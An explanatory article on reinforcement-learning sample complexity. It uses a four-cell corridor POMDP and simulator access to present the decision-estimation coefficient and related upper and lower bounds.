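# Partially Observable MDPs and Learning with a Generative Model as Tests of General Sample-Complexity Theory

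## What is being learned, and what counts as a sample?

Reinforcement learning studies how a learner can find a good way of acting in an environment whose rules it does not know, using data from that environment. The sample complexity of a problem is the amount of data the learner needs. Researchers have worked out this amount for many kinds of problem, usually with a new argument for each. A general theory would replace those arguments with one quantity, computable for any interactive learning problem, that determines how many samples the problem takes.

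Two settings, both variations on the Markov decision process (MDP), serve as tests of general sample-complexity theory. In a partially observable MDP, the learner never sees the state of the environment, only observations that give partial information about it. In learning with a generative model, the learner has a simulator and can try any action in any state any number of times.

### A corridor with four cells

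A Markov decision process (MDP) has S states, A actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a rule for rewards. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and the learner always sees the current state.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a small example that suffices for most purposes. Four cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. A walker starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability and can choose to move east or west. Each action moves it in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, except that it stays put if it hits an end wall. The example has no explicit rewards, so we add a reward of 1 for each action the walker takes while in cell 3, and 0 for any other action.

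Each episode lasts H steps, where H is the horizon. If H = 3, only the walker's first two moves matter, because the third action earns the current cell's reward and then the episode ends.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the average total reward from following it. We can find the best policy by working backward from the last move. With one move left, cells 2 and 4 are each worth 0.9 and cell 1 is worth nothing. With two moves left, cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and cell 2 is worth 0.9. Cell 4 is worth 0.99, since a failed move west leaves the walker against the wall with a second try. The best policy's value is the average over the three starting cells, which is 0.9.

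Many papers replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum of rewards equals the average undiscounted sum in a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

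So far this is planning, because the rules are known, and it becomes learning when some of the rules are unknown. For example, the learner might know the layout of the corridor but not the chance of slipping. Its model class (the set of environments it considers possible) then contains one corridor for every slip rate.

### Hiding the state

Now suppose the walker cannot see which cell it is in. It sees "goal" in cell 3 and "empty" in the other three. The corridor is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state is hidden and whose observations depend on that state.

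*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that remembering the past gains nothing in an MDP, because some policy that looks only at the current state is optimal (with a fixed horizon, it may also need to know how many steps remain). In a POMDP, a policy can no longer be a rule from states to actions, and memory matters. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) therefore defines a policy as a map from the whole history of observations and actions to a choice of action.

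The history has a convenient summary, the belief: the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b,

b′(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′) × Σ_s Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the symbol ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to 1. At the start the belief is one third each on cells 1, 2 and 4. Kaelbling and colleagues follow a walker who goes east and sees "empty": the belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for cells 1 to 4. After a second move east, and "empty" again, it is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the walker is probably pressed against the east wall. Nothing else in the history would help the walker predict or choose better.

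A calculation with the same numbers shows why memory helps. Suppose one useful move remains. A walker who has gone east twice, seeing "empty" both times, should turn west, which reaches the goal with probability 0.68. A walker who has gone west and then east, also seeing "empty" both times, is probably in cell 2 and should continue east, which reaches the goal with probability 0.77. The best move differs even though the two walkers have the same latest action and observation.

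Hiding the state also lowers the best achievable value. With H = 3, the best policy in the hidden corridor goes east first and has value 0.63, compared with 0.90 when the walker sees its cell. The walker knows the rules perfectly in both cases, so the loss comes only from hiding the state. When researchers ask how fast a learner approaches the best policy in a POMDP, they compare the learner with the best policy that doesn't see the state, whose value here is 0.63.

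Neither way of writing the policy is cheap. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) gives the drawbacks: policies on histories scale badly with time, and policies on beliefs scale badly with the number of states. With O possible observations there are O^h × A^(h−1) histories at step h, which in this two-action, two-observation corridor comes to about 550 billion at step 20. The belief has a further drawback for a learner. Its update uses the very probabilities the learner is trying to find out, so a walker who does not know the slip rate cannot compute its own belief exactly. (In the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn a POMDP does grow exponentially with the horizon.)

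### Three forms of access

The second alteration leaves the state visible and changes how the learner collects data. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, define a generative model, or simulator, as a randomized procedure that takes a state and an action and returns the reward and a random next state drawn from the transition probabilities for that pair. They describe it as giving less information than a full table of the probabilities but more than a single irreversible run through the environment. The idea dates from 1999, but accounts differ on whom to credit. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, credits Kearns, Mansour and Ng, while Chen and colleagues credit Kearns and Singh.

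*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) compares the forms of access to the environment, three of which are relevant here.

| Access | What the learner may do | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Play a whole episode from the start and watch | Start at random in cell 1, 2 or 4 and walk |
| Local simulator | Also go back to any state it has already visited and continue from there | After one visit to cell 3, restart there at will |
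| Simulator | Name any state and any action, and receive an independent sample of the next state and reward | Ask 100 times what east does in cell 2, and get cell 3 about 90 times |

The simulator removes the problem of exploration, which is reaching the states the learner needs to know about. No episode in the corridor starts in cell 3, so an online learner has to reach that cell before it can observe what happens on leaving it. With H = 3, it can observe such a departure in at most 60% of episodes. A learner with a simulator can sample transitions from cell 3 directly. Exploration is a small nuisance in a corridor with four cells, but in a large environment the states that matter may be very hard to reach.

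Learning with a simulator is no harder than learning online, though the sample count changes from episodes to queries. To imitate an episode, the learner takes a start state, uses its policy to choose an action, and queries the simulator for the outcome. It repeats this from each returned state until it has made H queries. Each next state in an MDP depends only on the current state and action, and the simulator draws each answer independently from the right distribution, so the resulting sequence has exactly the distribution of a real episode. Any online algorithm can therefore run on these sequences with the same guarantee, using TH queries if it needed T episodes.

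The simulator answers queries about named states but does not by itself supply a start state. If the learner does not know the start distribution, one can add a dummy first step with a single state and a single action whose outcome is the start state, which brings the number of queries to H + 1. Chen and colleagues use the same device in a different proof.

*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of early results, gives the same conclusion as a one-line rule, without the count of queries. The argument also places the local simulator between the full simulator and online learning, because a full simulator can imitate a local one, and a learner who never uses the local simulator's resets is learning online. The argument needs more caution for a POMDP, because the learner has to observe each new state and pass it back to the simulator, which may not be possible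 when the state is hidden.

### What to count, and how to judge

Kakade counts calls to whatever data source the learner has. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count episodes, and note that this agrees with other conventions up to a factor of H. That factor accounts for the entire apparent penalty in the imitation argument, because T episodes and TH queries are the same amount of data when both are measured in single transitions.

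Conventions of this kind can make the same theorem appear to give different bounds. Chen and colleagues show that, for small enough ε and up to logarithmic factors, an online algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions. They allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so values can reach H. Krishnamurthy and colleagues scale rewards so that the total for an episode is at most 1. An error of ε on that scale is an error of Hε on the other, and substituting it turns SAH⁴/ε² into SAH²/ε² without changing the learning problem. Chen and colleagues also allow the transition rule to differ from step to step, so the learner has SAH distributions to learn instead of SA (24 in the corridor instead of 8). Comparing exponents of H across papers therefore requires checking these choices first.

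The standard of success is a separate choice. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning evaluates only the learner's final policy, whose value must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. In the visible corridor with ε = 0.05, any final policy with a value of at least 0.85 is good enough, regardless of performance during learning.

Regret is the sum, over all T rounds of learning, of the gap between the best value and the value of the policy the learner played. If the best value is 0.9 and a learner plays an experimental policy with value 0.3 for 100 episodes, then plays optimally ever after, its regret is 100 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 60. Under PAC learning, the same episodes count as 100 samples regardless of the policy's value.

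Low regret implies PAC learning. Chen and colleagues show this by picking one of the T played policies at random. Its average shortfall is the total regret divided by T, so by Markov's inequality the shortfall is at most regret/(Tδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Converting a PAC learner into an online algorithm gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the learner needs C/ε² episodes, each adding at most 1 to the regret, and then plays its final policy for the remaining rounds, each adding at most ε. Ignoring the chance of failure, the total regret is at most C/ε² + εT, which is about 2C^(1/3)T^(2/3) for the best choice of ε. Good online algorithms have regret that grows only as the square root of T, because they keep improving their policies as they play.

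With a simulator, the usual standard is PAC. Regret is the total reward lost during learning, so it doesn't apply to simulator queries, which neither earn nor lose reward.

### The model from supervised learning

Supervised learning has a general theory of sample complexity. The learner receives a set of labelled examples, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and must predict the labels of new ones. For yes-or-no labels, the key quantity in this theory is the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "yes to every number above t", with one rule for each t, has VC dimension 1. These rules can give a single point either label, but none of them can label the smaller of two points yes and the larger no.

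Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1989 that a class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The number of examples needed is about d/ε if some rule in the class is perfect, and about d/ε² if none is, up to logarithmic factors and a term for δ. The result is appealing because d gives both an upper and a lower bound on the number of examples the best algorithm needs, and one can find d without designing an algorithm.

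Kakade explains why this does not simply carry over. The learner does not receive a training set from the environment, since what it sees depends on what it does. Each observation is only partly labelled, because the learner sees the immediate reward but its goal is long-term reward. Training and testing also overlap, so time spent improving a policy is often time not spent using it. In 2003, Kakade wrote that reinforcement learning still had no formal definition of sample complexity.

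A counterpart of the VC dimension would therefore have to depend on both the model class and the form of access, and give upper and lower bounds on the number of samples required. The leading candidate is the decision-estimation coefficient, which weighs the reward a decision gives up against the information it yields, and so requires a way to measure information.

### Telling two environments apart

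The usual measure is the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q, add up (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all outcomes x. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they share no outcome. (Some papers halve it.)

For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the squared distance is (√0.5 − √0.6)² + (√0.5 − √0.4)², or about 0.0101. Telling the coins apart takes on the order of the reciprocal, roughly 100 flips. This is because one minus half the squared distance, here 0.9949, multiplies over independent flips. The product falls to 0.60 after 100 flips and to 0.006 after 1,000. If the two coins are equally likely beforehand, the error rate of the best possible guess lies between a quarter of the square of this product and half of the product. So after 100 flips every method errs at least 9% of the time, and after 1,000 the best method errs less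 than 0.4% of the time.

A coin that never lands heads and one that lands heads 1% of the time differ in probability by only 0.01, a tenth of the earlier gap, yet their squared distance is 0.0100, almost the same as before. This is appropriate because a single head identifies the second coin, and that coin is likely to land heads within a few hundred flips. Total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is ten times smaller for this pair than for the first. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite in one direction for this pair.

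Suppose the slip rate in the corridor is either 0.1 or 0.2. If the walker sees its cell, each move reveals whether it slipped. The squared Hellinger distance between the outcome distributions under the two rates is then 0.020 for one move and 0.040 for two. One simulator query also gives a distance of 0.020.

When the state is hidden, the first move gives no information about the slip rate. A walker going east, for example, reaches the goal if it started in cell 2 and did not slip, or started in cell 4 and slipped, and these two probabilities add up to one third whatever the slip rate is. All the information comes from the second move. The information from an episode is 0.0062 if the walker goes west first, more than three times the 0.0017 if it goes east first. But going west first earns much less reward, at most 0.37 against 0.63 when the slip rate is 0.1.

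Learning the slip rate is worth the samples it takes only if the result could change the learner's policy. In this corridor it could not, because going east first is the better policy at either slip rate. A theory that counted the samples needed to learn the slip rate would therefore overstate the difficulty of the problem.

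## How does the decision-estimation coefficient measure the difficulty of a learning problem?

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures how much reward a learner must give up to find out which environment it is in. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* and used it to prove upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds cover many kinds of problem because those problems all fit one protocol.

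### The protocol

In the protocol called decision making with structured observations (DMSO), the learner picks a decision π in each of T rounds, and the environment returns a reward and an observation. Both are drawn from a distribution M*(π) that depends only on the decision. A model is any rule that gives each decision a distribution over rewards and observations, and M* is the true model. The learner does not know M*, but it knows a class of models that contains it.

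In the corridor, a round is an episode and a decision is a whole policy. The reward is the episode's total reward, and the observation is everything the walker saw. In the simpler A-armed bandit, a decision is one of A actions ("arms"), and the learner observes only the reward. POMDPs fit the protocol if policies may depend on the history, and learning with a simulator fits if a decision can be a query to it.

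f_M(π) is the average reward of decision π under model M, and π_M is the best decision under M. The regret of a round is f_M*(π_M*) − f_M*(π). All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### The formula as a game

The DEC is defined relative to a reference model M̄, which one can think of as the learner's current guess:

dec_λ(M̄) = min_p max_M E_{π∼p}[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − λ D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

Here p ranges over probability distributions on decisions, M ranges over the model class, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance.

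The formula gives the value of a game between the learner and an adversary. The learner first chooses p, then the adversary sees p and chooses the true model M. The difference f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) is the regret of the learner's decision if M is true. The distance D² measures how well one round's outcome would distinguish M from the guess M̄. The adversary therefore looks for a model under which the learner's decisions do badly and fail to reveal that the guess is wrong.

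The parameter λ is the amount of regret the learner will accept in return for one unit of information. Raising λ gives more weight to information, so the DEC falls. How quickly it falls determines how hard the problem is. The DEC of a whole class, dec_λ, is the largest value over all reference models.

For the hidden corridor with an unknown slip rate, the DEC is 0 for every λ because one policy is best at both rates, and the learner can play it without regret whichever rate the adversary picks.

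### Bandits with and without full feedback

For the A-armed bandit, Foster, Kakade and colleagues bound the DEC from below with a family of A + 1 models. Under the reference model, every arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Model M_i differs only on arm i, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ. The squared Hellinger distance between M_i and the reference model is about Δ² on arm i and zero on every other arm.

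Suppose the adversary picks i uniformly at random. Whatever p the learner chose, it hits the good arm with probability 1/A. Its average regret is Δ(1 − 1/A) and its average information is about Δ²/A, so for large A the value of the game is at least about

Δ − λΔ²/A.

A small gap Δ causes little regret and a large one is easy to detect, so the worst gap lies in between. It is Δ = A/(2λ), which gives a DEC of about A/(4λ). With 10 arms and λ = 100, keeping the factor 1 − 1/A gives a worst gap of 0.045 and a lower bound of 0.020.

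The matching upper bound comes from probability matching. Under mild conditions, the value of the game stays the same if the adversary must first announce a probability distribution over models. The learner can then play each arm with the probability that it is the best under that distribution, which keeps the value at or below A/(4λ), or 0.025 in the example.

Now suppose that after each round the learner also sees the reward every other arm would have given. It can then play the arm that is best under M̄. Its regret under M is at most the amount by which M̄ underestimates the reward of the arm that is best under M, plus the amount by which M̄ overestimates the reward of the arm played. Neither amount can exceed the Hellinger distance D between the two models' outcomes, since each outcome now includes the rewards of all arms. The payoff is therefore at most 2D − λD², which is never more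 than 1/λ. This bound does not depend on the number of arms, because the learner can observe an arm's reward without playing it.

Another example shows why the coefficient uses Hellinger distance. Suppose the later binary digits of the best arm's reward encode that arm's index. The average reward hardly changes, but with many arms, a single pull of the best arm now identifies it almost surely. Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that the optimal regret is then of order A once T exceeds A, because the learner only needs to try each arm once. In the ordinary bandit, it is of order √(AT). A measure based on differences in average reward would not capture this extra information, but Hellinger distance reflects any difference between two distributions.

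The same property makes observations useful in reinforcement learning. In a finite-state MDP, a learner that saw only the total reward of each episode could need exponentially many episodes in H. Seeing the states and actions in each episode reduces the DEC to a polynomial in S, A and H, divided by λ. In general, discarding part of the observation never lowers the DEC, and adding an irrelevant observation leaves it unchanged.

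### From estimates to decisions

The game also yields an algorithm, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues call Estimation-to-Decisions. Each round has three steps:

1. An estimation procedure turns the data so far into an estimated model M̂.
2. The learner solves the game with M̂ as the reference model, which gives a distribution p over decisions.
3. The learner draws a decision from p, plays it, and adds the outcome to the data.

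Playing the best decision for M̂ would be simpler, but the learner could get stuck with a wrong estimate that its decisions never test. Solving the game forces it to try other decisions when they could matter. For bandits, an older rule called inverse gap weighting approximately solves the game. It plays every arm with some probability, which is lower the further the arm's estimated reward is below the highest estimate.

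The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let D_t² be the average squared Hellinger distance, under the distribution p of round t, between the true model and the estimate. Then

regret in round t = [regret in round t − λD_t²] + λD_t².

The bracket is the payoff of the game when the adversary picks the true model. The true model is in the class, so the adversary could have picked it, and the payoff is at most the value of the game. Adding up the rounds gives

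total regret ≤ T · dec_λ + λ · Est,

where Est is the sum of the D_t² and the DEC is the largest value over the references that the estimator may produce. The argument turns a decision problem into an estimation problem. The estimate need only be accurate for the decisions the learner actually tends to make, because D_t² is an average under p.

For a finite class of N models, Vovk's aggregating algorithm keeps the expected value of Est below the natural logarithm of N, which is about 13.8 for a million models. The algorithm starts with weight 1/N on each model, and after each round it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. The estimate is the weighted average of the models. Because the true model starts with weight 1/N, the average's total log-probability for the observed outcomes is at most log N below the true model's, and this difference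 bounds the expected Hellinger error.

Even the logarithm of the number of models can be too large. Foster, Kakade and colleagues prove a second bound that replaces it with the logarithm of the number of candidate decisions, but the DEC must then be computed for a larger class that also contains all mixtures of the original models. For bandits with A arms, the estimation term becomes log A. Choosing the best λ gives a regret over T rounds of at most √(AT log A) for the ordinary bandit and 2√(T log A) with full feedback. With 1,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, the full-feedback bound is about 530, while the ordinary bandit bound is about 8,300, hardly better than the trivial bound of 10,000.

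### Why no algorithm can do much better

To measure difficulty, the DEC must give both an upper bound and a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. With an upper bound alone, it would be a tool for designing algorithms.

The proof starts by running an arbitrary algorithm on the reference model M̄ and recording p, the average distribution of its decisions over the T rounds. The algorithm was not trying to solve the game, but p is still a legal move in it. There must therefore be a model M in the class for which

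regret of p under M ≥ dec_λ(M̄) + λ × information that p gives about M.

The remaining step is to show that the algorithm also has high regret when M is the true model. If its decisions give little information, its data look much the same under M as under M̄, so it makes similar decisions and incurs the regret. If they give more information, it may detect the difference and do better under M. But the regret in the inequality is then higher to begin with, by enough to offset the improvement.

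For any λ above about √T, every algorithm has regret of at least min{T · dec_λ, λ} on some model in the class with moderate probability, up to constants and logarithmic factors. This bound uses a restricted DEC, in which the adversary may only choose models whose best reward exceeds that of the reference model by at most about λ/T. Some such restriction is unavoidable because, for some classes, the unrestricted DEC is larger than the regret that a good algorithm achieves.

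In the A-armed bandit, the worst gap is about A/λ, so the restriction requires A/λ to be at most about λ/T, which holds once λ reaches about √(AT). At that value of λ, the lower bound T · A/λ is also about √(AT), which is known to be the optimal regret. The upper bound above is therefore too large by a factor of √(log A).

Together, the two bounds give a test of whether a problem can be learned. Suppose the estimation error grows no faster than T^q for some q below 1. Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, regret of order T^c with c below 1 is then achievable exactly when the DEC shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of 1/λ. They describe this as a coarse test, best used as a sanity check. The bounds are more informative because they also give the rate.

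### A fixed budget of information, and separate exploration

Two years later, Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, changed how information enters the game. In their constrained DEC, the adversary pays no penalty for information but may choose only models that stay within a Hellinger radius ρ of the reference:

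min_p max_M E_{π∼p}[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ], subject to E_{π∼p}[ D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ] ≤ ρ².

The natural radius is ρ = √(1/T), because the squared distances then add up to about 1 over T rounds, which is roughly when two models become distinguishable. The constrained DEC at this radius is thus the worst regret per round that can go undetected for all T rounds.

The constrained DEC can be smaller than the best bound obtainable from the penalized DEC, and it gives tighter results, even though penalties and constraints are often interchangeable in optimization. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the optimal regret lies between T times the constrained DEC at radius √(1/T) and T times its value at radius √(log N / T), where N is the number of models. The lower bound holds for expected regret and no longer needs the restriction to nearby models.

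It also allows the reference M̄ to be a mixture of models in the class, which draws one of them independently at random in each round. Estimation-to-Decisions uses such mixtures because its estimates are weighted averages. The earlier lower bound covered only references inside the class, which left an arbitrarily large gap for some classes. Foster, Golowich and Han proved that the difficulty caused by mixtures would affect any algorithm.

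In PAC learning only the final decision counts, so the learner can explore with one distribution and choose its final decision from another. The PAC version of the DEC therefore gives the learner two distributions, q for exploring and p for the final output:

min_{p,q} max_M E_{π∼p}[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ], subject to E_{π∼q}[ D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ] ≤ ρ².

The same two radii give lower and upper bounds on the expected shortfall of the final decision. For the A-armed bandit, a learner that explores uniformly gets about Δ²/A of information per round about a gap of size Δ, so the gap can go undetected only if it is below about ρ√A. At ρ = √(1/T), this threshold is √(A/T), so the learner needs about A/ε² rounds to find a decision within ε of the best.

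A bandit with one extra decision shows how much the two versions can differ. The bandit has a million arms that all pay 1/2 on average, except that one may pay slightly more. The extra decision, added here for illustration, is an "inspection" that pays nothing but shows a sample reward from every arm. T is one million, so ρ = 0.001. That is too few rounds to find a slightly better arm by pulling arms one at a time.

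A PAC learner can inspect in every round, so it misses only gaps below about 0.001, and its final decision is within about 0.001 of the best. A learner judged by regret loses 1/2 for each inspection. If it inspects in a fraction x of rounds, it can miss gaps of up to 0.001/√x, and its loss per round is about x/2 + 0.001/√x. This loss is smallest at x = 0.01, where it is 0.015 per round, or 15,000 in total. The total grows as T^(2/3), the same rate that came from converting a PAC learner into an online one. The PAC version of the DEC is the natural one for a simulator.

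### The missing factor

One gap remains between the upper and lower bounds: the cost of estimation appears only in the upper one. In terms of the number of rounds needed to bring the average regret per round down to ε,

rounds implied by the DEC ≤ rounds needed ≤ rounds implied by the DEC × estimation cost,

up to constants and logarithms. Linear bandits show that the extra factor can be real. A decision in a linear bandit is a vector of length at most 1 in d dimensions. Its average reward is its inner product with an unknown vector θ, and each reward comes with random noise.

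| Problem | Implied by the DEC | With estimation cost | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-armed bandit | A/ε² | (A log A)/ε² | A/ε² |
| Linear bandit in d dimensions | d/ε² | d²/ε² | d²/ε² |

The lower bound is tight for the A-armed bandit and the upper bound is tight for the linear bandit, so no single correction to either bound would fix both cases.

A rough count shows where the second factor of d comes from. Suppose first that θ is either zero or has length ε and points along one of the d coordinate axes. The learner has to spread its attempts over all d axes, so each round gives it about ε²/d of information about the axis θ points along, and it needs about d/ε² rounds. The DEC makes this kind of comparison, between a reference and one alternative at a time.

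Suppose instead that every coordinate of θ is either ε/√d or −ε/√d. To find a good decision, the learner must get most of the d signs right. A decision has length at most 1, so each round gives about ε²/d units of information in total, shared among all the signs. Each sign requires about one unit, so the learner needs about d²/ε² rounds. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first problem takes about 10,000 rounds and the second about a million.

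Both Foster papers left this gap open. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) still described the precise trade-off between the two kinds of complexity as largely unsolved.

### Lower bounds that count estimation

Statisticians have long had methods for proving lower bounds that account for the difficulty of estimation. Le Cam's two-point method compares two hypotheses, much as the DEC does. Fano's method compares many at once, which improves the lower bound by a factor of the logarithm of their number. Its classical form assumes that the learner's actions don't affect the data and that no decision is good under more than one hypothesis. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) removes both assumptions.

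The interactive Fano method starts from a probability distribution over models and from "ghost data", a record of T rounds drawn without regard to which model is true. An algorithm that sees only ghost data can succeed only by luck. The method measures how far, on average, the real data diverge from the ghost data. Processing the data cannot increase this divergence, so it limits how much more likely the algorithm is to succeed with real data than with ghost data.

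For example, suppose that an algorithm with ghost data finds a good decision with probability 1/1,000. To raise this to 1/2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and ghost data must be at least 2.76. If rewards have normal noise with variance 1, each round adds at most 1/2 to the divergence, so the algorithm needs at least 6 rounds. If the probability with ghost data is 1/1,000,000, it needs at least 13. The bound grows with the logarithm of the inverse of this probability.

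The method includes older methods as special cases. For instance, comparing a single model with ghost data from a reference model recovers the DEC lower bound. For linear bandits, using many models in the comparison gives the correct d²/ε² bound.

Two papers from 2026 extend the method to rare but large losses. *Generalizing the Fano inequality further* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no event of success with any bounded function of the loss, which gives lower bounds on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) gives lower bounds on the regret that an algorithm can guarantee not to exceed with probability 1 − δ. For the A-armed bandit this bound is of order √(AT log(1/δ)), so lowering δ from 10% to 0.1% raises it by a factor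 of about 1.7. The paper also covers learners that see their data only after privacy noise has been added, for which the bound is higher.

### Guessing without data

Chen, Foster and colleagues use the fractional covering number to measure how hard it is to guess a near-optimal decision without data. The learner chooses a distribution over decisions, and an adversary then picks the model under which a decision drawn from that distribution is least likely to be within ε of the best. If the learner's best distribution guarantees success with probability 1/N, the fractional covering number is N. For A arms it is at most A, because a uniform guess finds the best arm with probability 1/A. For linear bandits it is exponential in the dimension d.

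When N is small, the learner can draw somewhat more than N decisions, so that one of them is very probably within ε of the best, and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on only those. This takes about N/ε² rounds.

In the other direction, at least about log N rounds are necessary. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) uses an argument for this that needs no information theory. Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, and that some algorithm finds a good decision within T rounds with probability at least 1/2, whatever the model. If fair coin flips replace the rewards, then with probability 2^(−T) they match the rewards the algorithm would have received, and it makes the same decisions as before. It therefore finds a good decision with probability at least 2^(−T−1) without seeing any data from the model, so N is at most 2^(T+1).

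A bandit problem is therefore learnable exactly when its fractional covering number N is finite for every ε. Chen, Foster and colleagues prove this for normal noise, and *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) gives an equivalent criterion for arbitrary noise, using 1/N. This settles whether learning is possible, but leaves an exponential gap in the number of rounds, between log N and N. No formula based on N alone could close the gap, because a bandit with N arms can need on the order of N rounds, while a linear bandit needs only a polynomial in log N.

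The criterion is also more complex than the VC dimension. A finite set of points and rules is enough to prove that a VC dimension is at least d. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that no dimension with this property can characterize which bandit problems are learnable. This result does not apply to the fractional covering number, because proving that it is large requires considering every possible decision, and there may be infinitely many.

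Hanneke and Wang also settle the case in which an adversary may change the reward function in every round. The same criterion applies once the class is enlarged to include all averages of its functions. This enlargement can turn an easy problem into a hard one. One example is the class of all functions from the interval [0, 1] to the values 0 and 1 that equal 1 on exactly half of the interval. If the function stays fixed, a random point is optimal with probability 1/2, so learning is easy. But two such functions can have an average that is 1 at a single point and 1/2 everywhere else. If the adversary picks one of these two at random in every round, no learner will find the best point.

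### Combining the two measures

The fractional covering number N does not measure how informative decisions are, and the DEC does not measure how hard estimation is, so Chen, Foster and colleagues combine them. Up to logarithmic factors and under mild conditions, the number of rounds needed is at least the larger of the DEC and log N. It is at most the product of log N and a DEC in which the adversary may also choose mixtures of models.

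A class that contains all its mixtures is called convex, and its two DECs are equal. The lower and upper bounds then differ by at most a square. For example, if both measures equal 100, the true value lies between 100 and 10,000. For linear bandits, the true value is at the upper end. Replacing the logarithm of the number of models with log N can also improve the bound greatly. For bandits whose average reward is a concave function of a d-dimensional decision, the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the class is exponential in d, while log N is only about d.

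Classes of MDPs are usually not convex. If the environment secretly draws one of two MDPs at the start of each episode, the learner faces a POMDP, because the hidden state includes which MDP was drawn. When a class is not convex, the DEC with mixtures can be much larger than the DEC without them, so the upper bound may be far too high. Using the smaller DEC instead would not be correct either. Chen, Foster and colleagues cite a class of POMDPs for which the number of rounds needed is not bounded by any polynomial in the smaller DEC and the logarithm of the number of policies.

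## Why are these two settings used to test a general theory?

Foster, Kakade and colleagues, who introduced the DEC, mention POMDPs and learning with a simulator in one sentence, as examples of problems that fit the DMSO protocol. Their table of nine lower bounds that the DEC recovers covers bandits and reinforcement learning in MDPs, but not POMDPs or simulators. The paper lists reactive POMDPs, a restricted kind, as a member of a larger family, but its closing discussion leaves the implications for POMDPs in general to future work.

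The protocol requires only that the learner make one decision per round and that this decision alone determine the distribution of the outcome. An environment that never resets does not fit, because each round would start in the state where the previous one ended. The general upper and lower bounds hold for any problem that fits, but applying them still requires working out the value of the DEC, which may be enormous. For example, guessing the ten-digit code of a safe fits the protocol (a decision is a code, and the reward is 1 if the safe opens) but takes billions of attempts.

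POMDPs and simulators are good tests of the general theory because researchers have already found many of the answers by other means, so one can compare the theory's results with them. This first requires writing each setting as a DMSO problem, which is straightforward for POMDPs but not for simulators.

### A POMDP as a decision problem

For a POMDP, a round is an episode and a decision is a policy that may depend on the whole history. The observation is the visible trajectory: every observation, action and reward, but no hidden state. If we count rewards as part of the observations, the probability of a trajectory under policy π is a product of two factors:

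Pr(trajectory) = Pr(π picks these actions, given the history at each step) × Pr(these observations, given these actions).

The learner knows the first factor because it chose the policy. The second factor is all the learner can ever find out about the environment. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all hidden-state sequences that could have produced the observations.

Two POMDPs with the same second factor are therefore the same model, even if their hidden states differ. For example, suppose we split the goal cell of the corridor into two copies that look and behave alike. The corridor would then have five hidden states instead of four, but every policy would produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities. The DEC would not change, since it depends only on rewards and distributions of visible outcomes.

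The number of policies is very large. A deterministic policy needs one action for each possible sequence of observations, since the observations determine its past actions. In the hidden corridor with H = 3, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 policies. With H = 20, there are about 2.1 million sequences, and even the natural logarithm of the number of policies is about 1.5 million.

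The models are far easier to count. A POMDP with S hidden states, A actions and O observations, whose rules stay the same from step to step, has about S²A + SO probabilities, or 40 for a POMDP the size of the corridor. If each probability can take a million values, the logarithm of the number of models is only about 550, and it does not grow with H.

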